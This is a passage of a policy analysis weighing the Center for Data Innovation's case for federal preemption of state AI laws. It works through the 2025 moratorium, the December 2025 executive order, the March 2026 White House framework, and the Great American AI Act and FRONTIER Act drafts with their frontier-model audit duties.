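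The lack of federal rules is also a constitutional problem. Castro is right that Congress may regulate interstate commerce, including AI services sold over the internet. But as Fu and Phillips-Robins explain, the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't bar states from legislating in a field without creating a federal scheme that regulates private actors. Defenders of the moratorium could reply that it gave companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, much as the 1978 law did for airlines.

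The commerce argument is weakest for laws governing a state's own institutions. Alvarez gives the example of a Texas court that requires filings to include a certificate that nobody used AI to fabricate evidence or citations. The House bill could have suspended such rules, so it went further than Castro's own proposal. He accepted state laws on AI in local government and election communications in his earlier May article, but the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing many of them.

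### Whether blocking the states would make Congress act

In his article, Castro argues that Congress should preempt state laws before passing its own because advocates of AI regulation are "forum-shopping" for the friendliest state legislature. He says they have "zero incentive" to compromise in Washington as long as they can do that, and that preemption would force them to negotiate.

Some evidence supports this. Obernolte said at the House hearing that state legislatures had resisted a federal privacy law in 2024 because they felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks." Similar AI bills have also moved from state to state. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that Colorado's law came out of a multistate working group and that several other states considered bills like it. But Virginia's governor vetoed one and Texas legislators drastically narrowed another, so forum-shopping is harder than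 Castro suggests.

The larger weakness in Castro's answer is that he considers only the advocates' incentives. A federal law also needs support, or at least tolerance, from the industry, which wants uniformity from Congress more than anything else. A moratorium would give it ten years of uniformity without having to accept a federal law in exchange. Companies satisfied with that would then need only 41 senators to block a federal law.

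Past cases support this objection. Carmakers saw no need for national emissions standards while only California had rules, but asked for them once New York and Pennsylvania were considering their own. Food manufacturers lobbied for preemption when many states were considering labeling bills. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress is most likely to act after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. The 2025 moratorium would have relieved the pressure on Congress from state laws just as it was building. A much shorter moratorium would have done less damage, because the industry would soon have faced state laws again. Obernolte himself hoped the pause would not need to last the full ten years.

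Blackburn doubted that Congress would act. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate on July 1, listing bills on online privacy and AI copies of people that had not passed. She had said in May that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a preemptive law.

Events since then support both sides a little. The states kept their laws, and Congress still hasn't passed a national framework. But Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had argued against each other over the moratorium in May 2025, introduced the FRONTIER Act together 14 months later, so state laws did not prevent negotiation. On balance, the moratorium would probably have made federal rules less likely. Passing the rules and the preemption in one law avoids that problem, and some opponents were open to it. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,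 said there was "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state laws alongside a federal framework, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*.

### Experiments, speed and expertise

Castro opposes state experiments with nationally distributed AI models. In a letter to Congress, 260 state legislators, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, disagreed. They wrote that states are "more nimble" than Congress and that a moratorium would freeze policy when "experimentation is vital." The attorneys general made a similar point in November about responding to new risks.

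Castro replies that the real danger is panic, and that legislators in a hurry pass laws that hurt the people they mean to protect. Colorado's 2024 law is a fair example of haste, but it doesn't follow that Congress should stop every state from acting for ten years. Alvarez notes that large language models did not exist ten years earlier, so legislators in 2025 could hardly know what they would be giving up the power to regulate.

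The Take It Down Act, Castro's own model of good AI legislation, suggests that state experiments can be useful. In 2024 alone, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins, 22 states passed laws against using AI to make child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexual images. Those laws did not stop Congress from passing the national law the following year.

Fu and Phillips-Robins would divide AI regulation between the states and the federal government. They argue that many uses of AI, such as evaluating mortgage applications, fall in areas where states have experience and local experiments work well. The development of large general-purpose models, they say, is closer to a single national market, and the federal government is better placed to hire people who can assess those models.

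That second point fits Castro's complaint that hundreds of state debates spread the few AI policy experts thin. He writes that this produces worse laws, and that a federal process would let researchers and startups concentrate on one set of rules. But state legislators have tried to pool expertise through the multistate working group, and the moratorium would have ended the state debates without starting a federal one.

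### Weaker standards, amnesty and Big Tech

Castro concedes that national standards could be weaker than the states' own. "Maybe the federal standard ends up stronger, maybe not," he writes, adding that Congress, unlike the states, has to weigh national security and competitiveness. The precedents include both tough food labels and weak labels for genetically modified food. Alvarez wants a federal floor and cites the vehicle rules California adopted under its exemption, which more than a dozen states copied. The greater risk for the Center may be that federal rules turn out too strict. Critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration have slowed innovation, and Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that a single AI regulator could become a similar bottleneck.

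Castro argues that preemption is not an amnesty because companies would still answer to courts and federal regulators. He says it would remove only "duplicative or conflicting state accountability." "Amnesty" is too strong a word for the moratorium, since criminal penalties and most ordinary lawsuits would probably have survived. But many of the duties it would have suspended had no federal equivalent. Maine, for example, had just required businesses to tell consumers when they might mistake a chatbot for a person, and the bill included no federal disclosure rule to replace that requirement. DLA Piper also found it unclear whether states could have investigated violations committed during the ten-year pause once it ended. If they could not, companies would have had something close to an amnesty for that period.

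Alvarez replies that large companies and their trade groups lobbied for the moratorium and would gain at least as much from it as small firms. The lobbying is good evidence of what large companies want, but it doesn't show that small firms would lose. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that the National Small Business Association also supported the moratorium, and Alvarez accepts that small firms' worries about compliance costs may have some basis.

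## Which AI rules would the Center leave to the states, and which to Congress?

In the November 2025 article, Castro would leave states their general laws and some control over how people use AI, but only Congress could decide how companies build it. States would give up less under this division than under the moratorium. But Castro is inconsistent about the division within the article, and the federal proposals the Center has praised since then divide authority in other ways.

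### Use, development and laws that single out AI

Under question 7, Castro compares AI to bicycles. He writes that states require cyclists to wear helmets, "but they don't regulate the physical design of bicycles." He says states could similarly regulate uses of AI, "such as how schools or police use AI," but not its development.

The bicycle comparison supports the Center's case less than it seems to. States can leave bicycle design alone partly because federal safety rules have covered it since the 1970s, including brakes and reflectors. No federal law sets similar rules for AI models, and Castro's precedents of airline safety and food labeling have the same weakness.

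Under question 11, Castro instead divides laws by whether they single out AI, regardless of whether they govern its use or development. States would keep their civil rights and consumer protection laws, but not AI-specific laws that protect people "only if a robot wrongs them."

The two tests conflict on a law that requires employers to audit their AI hiring tools for bias. States could keep the law under question 7 because it regulates use, but would lose it under question 11 because it is specific to AI. The same is true of a law that requires landlords to tell applicants when software has scored them.

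| Example of a state law | If states lose only development rules (question 7) | If states lose all AI-specific rules (question 11) | Under the 2025 moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on discrimination in hiring | Stays | Stays | Probably stays |
| Bias audits for employers that use AI to hire | Stays | Goes | Suspended |
| Limits on police use of facial recognition | Stays | Goes, read literally | Probably suspended |
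| Audit of training data before a model's release | Goes | Goes | Suspended |
| Published safety frameworks from large developers | Probably goes | Goes | Suspended |

Castro's answers are consistent if he means that states can govern their own institutions but should apply only general laws to private companies. He may mean this, since both of the uses he names, schools and policing, are mostly government activities. This reading would also fit his first article of May 2025, which asked Congress to preempt broad rules on how companies develop "and use" AI but accepted state rules for public education and local government. But it would make the bicycle comparison misleading, because helmet laws apply to private cyclists.

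### Whether existing law is enough

Both tests rely on Castro's claim that existing law already covers most harms from AI. Discrimination is illegal, he writes, whether a company makes its decisions with "AI, Excel, or a dartboard." His example of Congress filling a gap is the Take It Down Act, which makes websites remove intimate images shared without consent but doesn't tell companies how to build image generators. The act is a good model for a narrow law, but it also shows that existing law had fallen short, and Congress didn't pass it until 2025.

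The dartboard argument is right about what the law forbids, but weaker on how anyone would discover a violation. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that software scored the application, let alone that it marks down people over 50. Notices and audits are meant to reveal this. Castro could reply that a state can require explanations from everyone, whether or not they use AI, just as federal credit law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, however they reached the decision. That reply works well for notices but less well for audits, which have to suit the tool.

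Question 15 is about a harder case, a teddy bear that talks to children in sexually explicit ways. Castro answers that sexual exploitation and obscene content are already illegal everywhere, and that a buyer could carry the toy into another state anyway. But a manufacturer whose chatbot unexpectedly talked this way might not have committed a crime, and the family would then probably have to rely on product liability or negligence law.

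AI developers dispute that those laws apply to chatbots. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* describes lawsuits over suicides and violence in which developers argue that a chatbot is a service, not a product, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use one for therapy. Yet the industry tells legislators that existing law is enough. Courts may well reject the developers' arguments, but if they accept them, a state limited to general laws would have to rewrite its liability rules for every kind of service to cover chatbots.

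### The December 2025 executive order

Cooley's *Showdown* explains that President Trump's order did not preempt any state law. Instead, the order directed federal agencies to pressure the states. The Justice Department was to sue over state AI laws, and the Commerce Department was to list "onerous" ones. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), states whose AI laws conflicted with the policy could lose some broadband money, and agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

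The order also directed White House advisers to write a bill overriding state AI laws in general. The bill was to make exceptions for state rules that protect children, deal with data center infrastructure or cover a state's own purchases of AI. Castro (2025), in *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, called the order "prudent and justified" while Congress failed to act, though he accepted that executive action alone could not settle the matter. He praised the exceptions because they let states make policies "affecting only their own operations or residents."

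The exceptions are narrower than this praise suggests. They limited what the advisers could propose to Congress, but did not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law. The child safety exception also fits poorly with Castro's answer about the teddy bear the month before. A state law on how chatbots may talk to children is a design rule for a nationally distributed product, the kind of rule argued against in question 15.

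Castro also welcomed the order's call to evaluate state laws on their merits, since some "may offer useful insights." He had been harsher in his November article, writing that state AI laws "hurt everyone." Opponents thought the president had no role in evaluating state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

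### The White House framework of March 2026

In four pages of recommendations published on March 20, 2026, the advisers asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," but did not define the term. States would keep generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They could not regulate AI development or penalize developers when someone else uses a model to break the law.

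As Just Security explains, "undue burden" comes from court decisions on when state laws interfere too much with interstate commerce. In those cases, judges weigh the burden on that commerce against the law's local benefits. The framework mentions only a law's burden on AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law on hiring software costs employers $5 million a year and prevents $20 million of harm to applicants. The law would probably pass the courts' test, but under the framework a judge might never consider the $20 million.

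The framework would also stop states from burdening the use of AI for anything that is lawful without AI. But AI can change the effects of an activity. Setting prices is lawful, for example, yet competitors who feed private data into the same pricing software can coordinate in ways that antitrust law was not written to cover.

In *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*, Castro called the framework "exactly the kind of AI agenda Congress should have been pursuing." He asked for a "light-touch" national law that would let states enforce their generally applicable laws, which is the test from question 11. He did not say how heavy a burden must be to count as undue.

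Castro liked the framework partly because it addressed specific harms such as AI-enabled fraud and put parental controls ahead of sweeping age checks. But much like the 2025 moratorium, it offered few federal rules in exchange for the state laws it would remove. According to Just Security, the framework would place obligations on AI developers only for child safety, and it had nothing on discrimination in jobs, loans or housing.

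### The Great American AI Act

In the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) divide state and federal authority almost exactly as Castro does in the bicycle comparison. Their June discussion draft would bar any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." It would still allow generally applicable laws, ordinary lawsuits, and laws on anything that happens once a model is deployed. States could still require bias audits of employers' hiring tools, and Colorado could still require notices to job applicants.

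In exchange, the draft would regulate developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* sets out the main duties:

- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it.
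- Frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, covering its intended uses, its risks and what they did about them.
- They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- The largest developers would have to hire independent auditors licensed by the Commerce Department.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Besides checking paperwork, the auditors would have to judge whether a developer had reduced such risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them, which is very hard to measure. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could receive the audit reports and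 sue, but a federal suit over the same violations would take priority.

The preemption and the main federal duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Since the first audit would be due within a year and later ones every six months, only about four rounds of audits would fit in that time.

The draft would preempt state rules on developing any AI model, but its federal duties cover only frontier models. If a state required tests of the training data for a small model that reads X-rays, the draft would block that rule without providing a federal one to replace it. The draft would also leave in place state laws on "offering" AI products, so a state might forbid companies to sell a hiring tool unless its developer had audited the training data. That rule would in effect regulate development, and courts would have to decide whether the draft preempted it. Neither problem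 is easy to fix by redrafting, because most rules on what a company may sell affect how it builds the product.

### The Center's response, and Maldonado's

In the Center's response, *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado called the draft one of the most serious federal attempts yet at a national framework. She listed transparency requirements, independent audits and a federal standard against conflicting mandates as "the right building blocks." She also asked the sponsors to make the audits more effective, let the computing threshold change over time, and ensure that the scope and duration of preemption "factors state concerns while enabling innovation."

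The last request was new, since Omaar and Castro had presented preemption as something the states needed to accept and had not asked Congress to adjust its length for them. The praise for audits also went beyond Castro's preference for existing law plus narrow additions. But it doesn't contradict his distinction between use and development, because the audits would be federal and would concern how companies build AI.

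ITIF announced Maldonado's appointment on June 1, 2026, days before the draft came out. She had retired in May after three terms as a Democrat in Virginia's House of Delegates, where she sponsored HB 2094, a bill on high-risk AI systems similar to Colorado's 2024 law. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025. She had also been vice chair of the AI task force at NCSL, which opposed the moratorium.

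Maldonado criticized the moratorium on May 13, 2025, the same day Omaar's statement praised it. She told Privacy Daily, in *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*, that ten years seemed "outsized for the speed at which technology evolves" and that the proposal considered only business interests. She also said states had a responsibility to fill gaps in federal law. Her position on the 2026 draft is compatible with this criticism, because the draft would preempt fewer laws for less time and add federal rules. Still, her request about scope and duration sounds like the same concern.

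One statement by a new employee is weak evidence that the Center has changed its mind, and its later articles suggest a change of emphasis at most. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), which Maldonado wrote for the Center in August, asks Congress for a single, regularly updated definition of a frontier model. One reason is that the number of models above 10^26 operations could grow from about 30 in 2027 to more than 200 by 2030. Another is that state definitions may diverge, though so far they have converged. New York amended its law in March 2026 to adopt California's wording, and Illinois uses the same threshold.

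The August article also calls rules on discrimination and data misuse a "separate, but important, layer," names Colorado's replacement law as an example, and says that such rules concern how people use a system. This description is much more favorable than anything Castro has written about Colorado, but it doesn't necessarily imply support for letting the states keep such rules.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (September 2026), by David Kertai, argues against laws that would make AI companies build an emergency shutdown for the government to use. It makes the same case against two bills in Congress and an order by California's governor. Kertai's main objections are that hackers would target the mechanism and that stopping a model doesn't repair systems it has already broken into. These objections apply equally to state and federal rules,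 so the Center would not accept a shutdown requirement just because it was national.

Castro raised a similar worry after the elections. In the Center's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), he warned that progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could together pass development pauses and "expansive regulations." He preferred a coalition that would fund AI safety research and speed up adoption in fields such as health care. If the progressive-populist coalition wrote the national rules, preemption would prevent states from offering companies looser ones.

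### Objections to the draft, and Congress after the elections

Many Democrats and safety advocates thought the June draft offered too little in return for preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Three House Democrats who lead their party's Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy wrote in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment."

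Business was friendlier to the draft, and TechNet, a network of technology executives, called it "a constructive starting point." But anyone who wants uniform rules for hiring or lending software has good reason to object, because the draft would leave those rules to the states. It would leave in force the Colorado and California laws that companies find hardest to reconcile.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier rules and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, according to Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the revised bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence." Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves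 on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still preempt state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Congress has moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

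Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Trump can still veto one. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes that the veto threat will lead to light regulation. It could equally lead to no federal standard, since Democrats have little reason to give up state laws for weak federal rules and Trump has little reason to sign strict ones.

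Proposed preemption has also narrowed, from nearly all AI-specific state laws in the 2025 moratorium to certain duties on frontier developers in the July bill. Trahan's November outline would let states keep stronger laws even on those duties.
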